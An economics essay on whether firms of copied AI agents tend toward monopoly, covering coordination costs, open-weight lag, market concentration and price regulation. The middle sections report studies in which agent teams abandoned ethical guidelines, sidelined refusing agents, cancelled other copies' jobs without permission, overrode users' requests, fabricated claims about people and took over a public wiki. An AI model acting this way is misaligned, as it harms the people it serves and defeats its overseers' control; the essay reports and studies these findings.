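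Each developer would have to separate the cost of building its agents from the cost of running them. The first figure should include experiments, failed runs, staff, purchased data and training environments, and the second should exclude free chips that are idle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how frontier developers allocate their compute, as a way to track progress in AI, and that outside evaluators would check the figures. The same figures would show the split between development and inference needed to estimate F.

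The test would also need a measure of output. Completed tasks of known difficulty would be better than tokens or hours, because a better agent may finish a job with fewer tokens, and an hour of a strong agent's work isn't the same product as an hour of a weak one's. Counting tasks separately for at least a few occupations would let the test detect economies of scope. Developers would also have to report the prices they pay for chips and electricity, or a firm with a cheap long-term contract would look efficient merely because it signed early.

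The test could then compare each developer's costs with those of smaller rivals at the same date and quality. It would still provide little evidence about costs at a trillion agent-hours, because Evans and Heckman's restriction would confine it to sizes that developers have already reached. Data from a developer that had run 5 billion agent-hours would provide no direct evidence about costs at two hundred times that size.

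## Whether teams of copies avoid the costs that limit firms

If copies of one AI work together with almost no misunderstanding, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, a firm can keep adding agents without the losses that build up in a human hierarchy. If coordination gets harder as the team grows, an hour of useful work costs more in a larger firm, and beyond some size two firms can do the same work more cheaply than one. In tests of teams of up to about fifty agents, the teams often did worse than Patel's view suggests, although some of their problems were easy to fix.

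### Dividing one job among copies

Copies share their trained parameters, but each one reads its own files and usually gets the others' information only through messages. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects performance on 32 puzzles, such as finding a route or putting items in order, that a single agent could usually solve. They gave each of two copies half the information and let them talk. Among the 11 models tested, the weakest were about half as successful in pairs as alone. More capable models lost less, but even the best did worse in pairs.

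The copies failed mostly in how they communicated. They stated facts that neither half of the information contained, didn't ask for what they lacked, didn't combine the two halves, or accepted the other copy's answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In a planning game, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. One agent can make a stone wall in that game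 in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

Across all the tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Adding agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who sorted the ways such teams fail into 14 types.

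Some of the benefit attributed to teamwork comes from making more than one attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies. In one, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated the answer were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote among five agents that never communicated was right 74.7% of the time. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage for the team once the lone agent could also make several attempts.

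The most recent test, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), used much stronger models on longer work. OpenAI's models wrote whole programs, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 subagents at once, and each program was scored by the share of hidden tests it passed. In the first row of the table, the agents had only a written description of the program. In the other rows, they could also run the original program and compare results. All the costs use the same price list, so differences in cost reflect how much text the agents processed.

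| Model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, description only | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The team scored a few points higher than the single agent but cost about three times as much. Even this small gain may be overstated, because more than half of the improvement in the last row comes from one program. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

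Subagents helped more on hard programs, where they added 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 for GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped as soon as its own checks passed, and an extra sentence telling it to examine the original program first raised its score by 6.7 points. The newest model worked longer without the reminder. In runs lasting many hours, a single agent that restarted with an empty conversation gained about as much as a new team for the same money. Better agents may therefore need teammates less, at least for writing software.

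### Adding more agents

According to *SquidAgent* (2026), two kinds of extra work arise whenever copies work in parallel. Each copy has to rebuild an understanding of the job that a single agent would already have, and someone then has to make the separate pieces fit together. Unless messages go through a coordinator, the number of possible conversations also grows much faster than the team, from 28 pairs among 8 agents to 496 among 32.

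Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build the same web applications. The text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they treat as the efficient size. But the customer gets one application whatever the size of the team, and the total text processed was lowest with one agent and kept rising as the team grew. They tested only one older model, and better software for organizing the agents can change the result. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that rejects clashing edits while the agents are still writing, instead of leaving them for the end. Scores rose steadily as the team grew from two to eight agents, but cost rose in proportion and the work took about as long as before.

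A team can also run out of separate tasks. Lyu and colleagues mention 16 Claude agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) capable of building the Linux kernel. *Avalon-M1* (2026) adds that the agents' progress stalled when they all ran into the same bug.

Copies are particularly prone to making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six chose option A and at least two chose option B. Giving each agent in a group a different number barely changed the total choosing A, from 160 of 216 requests to 158. But the choices now varied within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished all the jobs.

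Copies of one agent may still work together better than a mix of different agents. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed pairs of overlapping code changes and found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent, compared with 41.7% of pairs from different agents. Same-agent and mixed pairs may come from different kinds of project, so this is weak evidence that sharing a model caused the difference.

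These costs matter only when jobs depend on each other. A firm could give each copy a tax return for a different, unrelated client with little coordination. Even a wasteful team may be cheaper than human workers. The subagents in the last row of the table cost an extra $8.80 per program, which is tiny compared with a programmer's salary. Coordination costs are therefore a weak obstacle to replacing human firms. They matter more when large and small firms of agents compete, because both pay the same price for computing.

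These experiments used far fewer agents than the firms Patel describes would, so they can't show whether the millionth agent is harder to manage than the thirtieth.

### Responsibility for the whole

A team can finish a job and still produce something its owner wouldn't want. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting projects and two software projects. The teams did better on business goals but worse on the developer's published guidelines for the model's conduct. If some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Refusals explain only part of the gap, since single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the guidelines, on a scale from 1 to 7, and still scored 2.27 points higher after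 the researchers removed every proposal that refused the request.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

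The agents could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. A $1,000 average pays for only 14 treatments.

Teams of copies of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single copy did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. An owner can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its record on another task.

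Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The programmers kept to their own modules. Teams less often ran the finished system on real data, less often noticed that it missed patients, and less often fixed the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

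Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to the level of the single agent. On the news task, teams came within a few points of the single agent, except those of Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

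Human firms also appoint people to oversee the whole organization, so copying doesn't remove the need for organization, but it does make a good organization cheaper to reproduce. A company that finds a useful role can add it to every team with a few sentences of instructions, whereas a hospital chain that wants a safety officer in each hospital has to recruit each one.

### Copies that work for different people

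*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that act for different people, as copies of one model do when two firms rent it. It compared a single agent acting for all the users of a shared resource with separate agents for each user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

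Larger groups also left more agents idle. In groups of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, but in groups of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. The larger groups faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason.

The same thing happened in a clinic with a full calendar, where 17 to 52 agents each tried to get a patient an urgent appointment. The clinic succeeded if it saw the patient in time and rebooked whoever lost the slot. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time and a single coordinator 84.3%. Better instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. The most important instruction was not to offer an urgent patient anything other than an appointment that day.

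Giving one agent control of everything therefore worked better by default, which favours doing work inside one firm. But the separate agents could catch up without a common owner. In a third setting, four users' agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Telling them which changes mattered most and having a lead cut the last one raised their result with Opus 5 from 81% to 97% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the single coordinator. A marketplace or an industry body could publish such priorities for agents that belong to different firms.

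### Whether copies share aims

Patel assumes that copies share the original's aims. That could mean being loyal to one another, being loyal to the owner, or pursuing whatever score the owner assigns, and the evidence differs for each.

How often copies interfere with each other depends on the model. In the contest over computing, where copies worked for different users, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other copies' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per session, and Opus 5 agents never did. None of these experiments gave copies a chance to protect one another at their owner's expense, so they don't show whether agents would collude.

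Agents become less loyal to their owners in groups, even when nobody intends harm. Paliskara and colleagues also had agents arrange shared meals and trips in which one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Most teams overrode that request at least once, and more than half of the Claude teams made up a claim about somebody. They also point to a group of OpenAI agents that took over a public wiki in 2026 while working together to solve a security task. Their shared goal didn't keep them within bounds their owner would accept.

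Agents follow assigned goals more dependably than employees do, which causes problems of its own. Shen and colleagues found that agents concentrating on a narrow part of a task dropped wider ethical limits, and the results looked better on the business measure. In the computing contest, sessions in which agents cancelled others' jobs usually produced more total value, so a manager who watched only the total would think the interference was good work. A firm of copies has less need to check that its workers are making an effort, but it has to check more carefully that it has asked for the right thing, because if the measure is flawed, every copy will pursue it.

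### What has happened to firms

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence for centralization predates AI agents. In their example of Mrs. Fields Cookies, people in the shops still did the baking. Such evidence doesn't show whether headquarters can also direct thousands of agents that plan their own work.

More recent evidence is mixed. Small firms drove the rise in new Chinese businesses, but large firms have adopted AI faster. One researcher ran the 16 agents that wrote the compiler, a task that would once have needed a team. Small firms can now attempt such work, but so can their larger competitors.

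The number of employees, the usual measure of a firm's size, is also becoming less reliable. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give the example of the payments company Klarna, which automated over 700 customer service roles using OpenAI's models. If an accounting firm replaced 700 of its 1,000 staff with agents and then doubled its sales, employment records would show a firm 70% smaller, even though its market share might have doubled. Researchers who measure size by headcount could therefore conclude that AI is breaking up large firms when it is making them larger.

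### A model in which the effect reverses

Ide and Talamàs offer a reason why small firms might flourish now and lose ground later. Their economy consists of people who work on problems of varying difficulty. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that person can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers, and more knowledgeable ones become solvers, who help workers when they get stuck. If doing a job takes one unit of a worker's time and each request for help takes h units of the solver's, one solver can support

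n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. With h at one half, a solver can support four workers who each solve half of their problems, or ten who solve 80%.

Then AI agents arrive, which any firm can rent and which all have the same knowledge. Ide and Talamàs call the AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. They illustrate the two cases with agents that can solve 42.5% and 85% of problems, in an economy where h is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Solving the model with those numbers gives these team sizes:

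| | Workers per solver, average | Workers per solver, largest teams |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Basic AI | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Advanced AI | 5.1 | 13.3 |

Basic autonomous AI makes firms smaller and advanced autonomous AI makes them larger, counting both AI workers and AI solvers. Before AI, the best solvers supervise the best human workers, who rarely need help. Basic agents are cheaper, so the best solvers switch to supervising them. But these agents get stuck on more than half of their problems, so each solver can supervise only 3.5 of them. About 11% of people also start to work alone, which nobody did before. An advanced agent gets stuck on only 15% of its problems, so one person can supervise 13.3 of them, and nobody works alone any more.

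If the model is right, a rise in small firms today may show only that AI is still basic in most occupations, and would be a poor guide to what happens once AI knows as much as supervisors. The change could come at different times in different occupations, because the same agent could be advanced in bookkeeping and basic in surgery. Researchers could therefore test the model now by comparing occupations. Firms should already be growing where agents match senior staff and shrinking where they match only juniors. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of merger lawyers in which AI took over document review and junior lawyers moved on to advising clients. They read this as the pattern for basic AI.

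The model also gives a reason to doubt Patel's idea of using copies as managers. In it, no firm uses an AI agent to supervise copies of that agent, because the supervisor would get stuck on the same problems. This conclusion is probably too strong, since the safety leads in the sepsis experiment were copies of the programmers and still helped. They knew no more than the programmers, but their job was to look at the work as a whole.

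The firms in this model are tiny, with one solver each in the main version, and they have no fixed costs. The model can therefore show whether AI tends to make teams larger or smaller, but not whether one company would end up owning all the teams. Every firm in the model can also rent the same AI, so no firm can gain an advantage by having a better one.

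## Whether a lead lasts

In Ide and Talamàs's model, all firms can rent equally good agents, but real firms can do so only while several developers sell agents of similar quality. A leading developer can charge monopoly prices without losing its customers only until rivals catch up, even if one firm could serve the whole market at the lowest cost. That could take a few months, or the lead could last indefinitely if no rival catches up.

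### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure, and a firm can run as many copies of them as its chips allow without the leading developer's consent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

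The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so how often models are released matters as well as how good they are. Suppose only one developer was trying to catch up, and it published a model every six months that was 64 days behind on the day of release. The lag would reach about 247 days just before each new release and average about 155 days.

Epoch AI averages open-weight models' lag behind closed models over time. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. The closed model isn't clearly better if the open model wins in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks.

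| Measure | Earlier lag | Latest lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks, average over the period | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Raschka, general index, on publication day | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| AISI, hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

These measures disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and even about individual models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, but on Raschka's index R1 was further behind than Meta's Llama 3.1 had been six months earlier. The gap was larger at the start. In 2023, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 on a set of tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis combined into one score.

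A lag of only a few months can mean a large gap in ability. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The gap can also change quickly. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis expected the release of its weights to cut the gap from 12 points to 3 (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it at 11 to 12 points. If the index still used the same tests, the closed developers had regained nearly all of their earlier lead.

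Open-weight models also do worse on tests that resemble an agent's job. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason for the difference is that open-model developers tune their models harder for the public tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 partly on two tests that developers couldn't have trained on and found it about eight months behind.

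The gap is also wider on longer tasks. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it performed like a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 in October, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models in July.

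Six months is therefore a more realistic estimate of the lag than three months for a firm that wants to run copied agents. All these figures compare models on public sale, so they miss any better model that a developer keeps for itself.

### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market where one firm has 60% and four have 10% each scores 4,000.

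Du estimates that the concentration index for paid use of language models fell by 54%, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is like going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. The four largest firms' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%, and OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The index fell by over 1,300 points in the first year but by only about 200 in the last.

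The fall in OpenAI's share accounts for more than the whole decline in the index. Its share fell from 65% to 34%, which cut its part of the index from 4,225 to 1,156, while the other firms' part rose from about 330 to 930. The market changed from one dominant supplier with small rivals to several large suppliers.

Du calls the 2026 figure moderately concentrated because it is under 2,500, the US authorities' threshold for a highly concentrated market until 2023. The threshold is now 1,800, which the market for models still exceeds.

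Du's market shares are uncertain because Du had to estimate them from proxies. The data cover prices, training costs and model characteristics, but not sales volumes. The choice of proxy matters a lot when one model costs a hundred times as much as another. If two developers process the same amount of text and one charges ten times as much, the index is 5,000 measured by text and about 8,350 measured by revenue. If DeepSeek's 13% reflects usage, its share of revenue was probably much smaller. Company accounts also show a different order at the top by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's.

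The technical lead changed faster than the market shares. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September 2026, followed that month by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and in October by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, while Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A day later, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen 2026) reported that Kimi had passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. By December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the index that Raschka uses.

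No developer kept a clear lead for even three months, which is hard to reconcile with a market that has room for only one. The pattern is consistent with an oligopoly, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for nearly all of the changes in the lead.

### Access to chips

Followers need chips to train a model and many more to run a large workforce of copies. Incumbents could use their older hardware to keep entrants out through limit pricing, which means charging too little for an entrant to cover its costs. Moving data from a chip's memory is the step that usually limits how fast a model produces text. By Matsuoka's figures for 2026, moving a petabyte costs an entrant with new chips about 17.4 cents and an incumbent with paid-off chips about 5.4 cents. If the incumbent charged 10 cents, it would earn 4.6 cents above its running costs, and an entrant matching that price would lose 7.4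 cents.

Waiting doesn't help the entrant. Its cost falls to about 7.2 cents by 2029 if memory prices return to normal, but by then incumbents have paid off their next generation of chips and can run them for 2.2 cents. Matsuoka expects the advantage to pass between incumbents, never to a newcomer. Matsuoka estimates that a newcomer that puts chips of its own design into a new data centre has a 25% chance of success, a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of a loss.

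The advantage belongs to whoever owns the chips, though, and that company may not have the best model. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from xAI. Old chips are also poorly suited to the largest models. A model the size of GLM-5.2 takes up about 750 gigabytes of memory, so it needs about ten of Nvidia's older H100 chips or three of its GB300s, and dividing a model among more chips slows it down. The coming Rubin generation moves about 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100, so an owner who is short of electricity may earn more by replacing old chips than by running them. Cheap old hardware therefore protects incumbents most in the market for small and medium-sized models, where followers are already close behind.

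Government rules can restrict access more abruptly. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them. One of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

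The lag would grow even if each model were as good as before. In the earlier example, a developer whose models were 64 days behind at release would be about 246 days behind on average if it published once a year, compared with 155 if it published every six months. Other developers could fill part of the gap, but on December 3 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. The rule may therefore lengthen the lead of the closed American developers, for reasons unrelated to the costs that define a natural monopoly.

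### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also catch up by distillation, which means training its own model on a rival model's answers. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous year's best models to fall toward $5 million by 2030, partly because of distillation and partly because developers can start from free open-weight models. If leaders could stop rivals from collecting their models' answers, catching up would cost more.

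US developers and security agencies are trying to stop rivals from copying leading models through distillation. 佘 describes several measures from autumn 2026, including action by three US security agencies, further accusations from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its efforts against distillation. Chinese developers then released no flagship model for about two months, which critics took as proof that they had depended on copying. 佘 disagrees, arguing that distillation can help a developer follow but not lead, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after the defences had tightened. Moonshot attributes the progress of the earlier Kimi K3 to its own architecture.

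One release is weak evidence either way. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, as Franzen notes, so Moonshot had already done the most expensive stage before the autumn, and developers keep the answers they collected earlier. The next Chinese model trained from scratch under the new restrictions would be a better test. The defences are also limited, because a supplier can hide its agent's reasoning but has to show customers the work it sells them.

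### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop, in which a lab's models help build their successors, could be the most durable advantage, because being ahead would help a lab get further ahead. But it doesn't necessarily put followers more months behind. If a lab's pace depends only on how good its current models are, a follower with the same methods and as many chips goes through the same stages as the leader, some months later. Its lag in months stays constant even as the gap in ability grows.

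Epoch AI's averages for early 2026, a gap of 8 points and four months, work out to roughly 2 points of progress a month. If AI researchers doubled that pace for every lab that reached a certain level, a follower four months behind would be 16 points behind. The lag in months would look no worse, but a customer comparing the two labs' agents on the same day would see twice the gap in points.

The lag itself grows only if the leader has something the follower will still lack when it reaches the same stage. Chips are the most likely example, since copied AI researchers need computing power both to think and to run experiments. Suppose progress rises with the square root of a lab's research computing, and the leader has four times as much as the follower. The leader then moves twice as fast. If the follower would now need four months at its own pace to reach the leader's level, a year later it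 would need 16 months to reach the leader's new level.

Other forces help the follower. Researchers publish methods or take them to new employers, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The follower can also rent the leader's newest public model as a research assistant, so both firms benefit from part of the loop, unless the leader keeps its best models for internal use.

So far the public record doesn't seem to show a runaway lead. The average lag measured by Epoch AI grew from three months to four, and the top position moved between companies throughout the autumn. However, any effect of the loop would appear first in private models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

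### Reputation and the habits of customers

A firm can keep its lead after a rival releases a better model if customers are slow to switch. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a month on agents, and a new model from another supplier would save it 5%. If its present supplier will catch up in three months, switching would save at most $150,000. Many firms would spend more than that on testing the new agents and rebuilding their routines. Customers therefore have less reason to switch when the best model changes often. Matsuoka thinks that long contracts, compliance rules and switching costs like these could keep prices up for the most capable models while cheaper ones become commodities.

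*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* examines a different source of inertia, the record of an agent's past work. It simulates a marketplace like the freelance sites Upwork and Fiverr. In each round, every agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve at one type of work. Customers can't observe an agent's skill. They see a public rating for each type of work, which comes from earlier results, and they see the price. In the main version, the score of a bid is

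rating^0.6 ÷ (price ÷ budget)^0.4

with some random variation added. An established agent with a rating of 0.9 that charges the whole budget ties with a newcomer rated 0.5 that charges only 41% of it. The newcomer has to work for less than half price to have an even chance.

The simulation also limits how many jobs an agent can do in a round, with a low limit representing a human freelancer and a high one representing an agent that its owner can copy. As the limit rises, the agents with the best ratings take a disproportionate share of the work because they no longer have to turn any down. When there is only one type of job, a single agent can dominate the market. This happened even in simulations of 100 agents that chose their actions at random.

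The effect was weaker when there were more types of job, because agents could build reputations in different niches. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. This result depends on the rule that a rating in one type of work is no evidence of skill in another. If clients took a good record in bookkeeping as a sign of skill in contract law, a copied agent could carry its lead from one market to another.

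In a separate test, eight language models and two simple rule-following programs competed for 100 rounds. The most successful, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, won 15.0% of the market, mainly by bidding low, and GPT-5 won 14.2%. These figures are weak evidence about copying because the marketplace offered 16 jobs a round and allowed each agent only three, so an agent could win at most about 19% of the jobs on offer.

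The simulation is easier for newcomers than some real markets. Ratings fade, so a result from ten rounds ago counts only a fifth as much as a new one, whereas a law firm's clients may remember a lost case for much longer. An agent that trains takes a public test that updates its rating. Skill also has a ceiling, so late starters can catch up with the leaders.

Reputation matters most when firms are otherwise equal. Two accounting firms that rent the same agent have the same skill from the first day, but if clients judge firms by their records, the older firm keeps winning work and adding to its record. If ratings belonged to the agent rather than the firm, the older firm would lose this advantage, but the developer that supplies the agent would become stronger.

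### What would tell the views apart

If competition from followers limits what the leader can charge, the profit margin on models of a given ability should disappear within about as many months as the followers lag behind. Du's prices show something like this for models that reason at length before answering. These models cost 83 times as much as other models in the third quarter of 2024 and half as much in the first quarter of 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. One quarter later, OpenAI's o3 had raised the ratio to 23. Each ratio rests on one reasoning model, so the pattern is only suggestive. If year-old models kept high margins while customers could download equally good ones for free, switching costs or reputation would be the more likely explanation. The natural monopoly view predicts that a single developer's margins would rise for years while its rivals gave up.

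Entry and exit are evidence about natural monopoly only if the reason for them is clear. A new developer reaching the top few without owning old chips would be strong evidence against natural monopoly. It would be evidence for natural monopoly if a well-funded developer left the market with a competitive model but revenue that had never covered the cost of its next model. If Moonshot fell behind because of the American rule on chips, that would be evidence about export policy and almost none about costs.

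When the product is a workforce, lags on long tasks should get more weight than lags on general indexes. If the lag on public benchmarks stayed at three or four months while the lag on tasks of many hours grew from seven months to a year, the leader's agents would be getting harder to replace even though benchmark scores stayed close. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluation group METR, measures ability on long tasks by how long human experts need for the tasks an agent can complete. But METR measures some models late and skips others, so its results don't yet allow a regular comparison of leaders and followers.

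None of these observations tests whether firms of copied agents will outgrow their rivals. To test that, researchers would have to compare firms that rent the same model on the same terms. If one of them grew several times faster than the others for years, its advantage would have to come from its data, its reputation or the way it organizes its copies, and a better model from another developer wouldn't remove it. If only firms with early or exclusive access to a developer's best agents pulled ahead, the cause would be the developer's lead in models.

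## Regulating prices and profits

If one developer came to supply nearly all AI agents, most other firms would be its customers, and its prices would affect the cost of almost everything. Governments have dealt with single suppliers of water, electricity and telephone calls for more than a century, mostly by controlling their prices. The same methods could work for agents, but some would be much harder to apply because chips and models lose value much faster than pipes do.

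### What a single supplier would charge

Suppose a supplier's data centres cost it $60 billion a year, and each hour that an agent works costs another 50 cents. Customers would use 90 billion agent-hours a year if the hours were free, and 20 billion fewer for every dollar added to the price. At $1.50 an hour they buy 60 billion hours, and the supplier exactly covers its costs. But it makes the most money at $2.50, where it sells only 40 billion hours and earns a profit of $20 billion. Customers pay a dollar more for the hours they still buy, and they go without 20 billion hours that were worth more than $1.50 each to them.

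Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, trace the effect on the firms that use AI. In their model, a foreign monopolist charges a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee that every firm pays to use AI at all. The firms sell slightly different products, and new ones enter until nobody makes a profit. Let σ measure how readily customers switch between the products. Each firm then charges σ/(σ − 1) times its running cost, and it needs sales of

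σ × (F + φ)

to break even, where φ is the access fee and F is its other fixed costs.

If σ is 5, an accounting firm charges 1.25 times its running cost, so an extra dollar of agent fees per tax return costs the client $1.25. Suppose clients spend $10 billion a year on accounting and each firm has other fixed costs of $1 million. A firm has a fifth of its sales left after running costs, so it needs $5 million in sales to cover its fixed costs, and the market supports 2,000 firms. An access fee of $1 million per firm doubles the sales each firm needs and cuts the number of firms to 1,000. Capping only the usage fee would achieve little, because the monopolist could collect the money through the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator has to control both fees.

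In this model, the monopolist typically sets its fees at the highest level at which firms still adopt AI. Workers lose their jobs despite the high price, which economists would normally expect to protect them by reducing adoption. The prices these workers pay as customers may not fall.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, consider a monopolist whose profits stay in the country. It produces less AI than competing developers would, which slows the spread of AI and reduces total output. Workers whom AI can replace lose less of their pay at first, but with suitable transfers every group of workers would be better off under competition.

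In the model, a government can restore the competitive result by capping the price at the competitive level or by taxing away the whole profit. A partial tax raises money but doesn't change the price. If the supplier in the example had to pay half its profit in tax, it would keep $10 billion at $2.50 an hour and less at any other price, so it would still charge $2.50. With a 100% tax, it would keep nothing at any price, and Jackson and Kanik assume that it would then produce the competitive amount. A real company with nothing to gain might let its costs rise instead.

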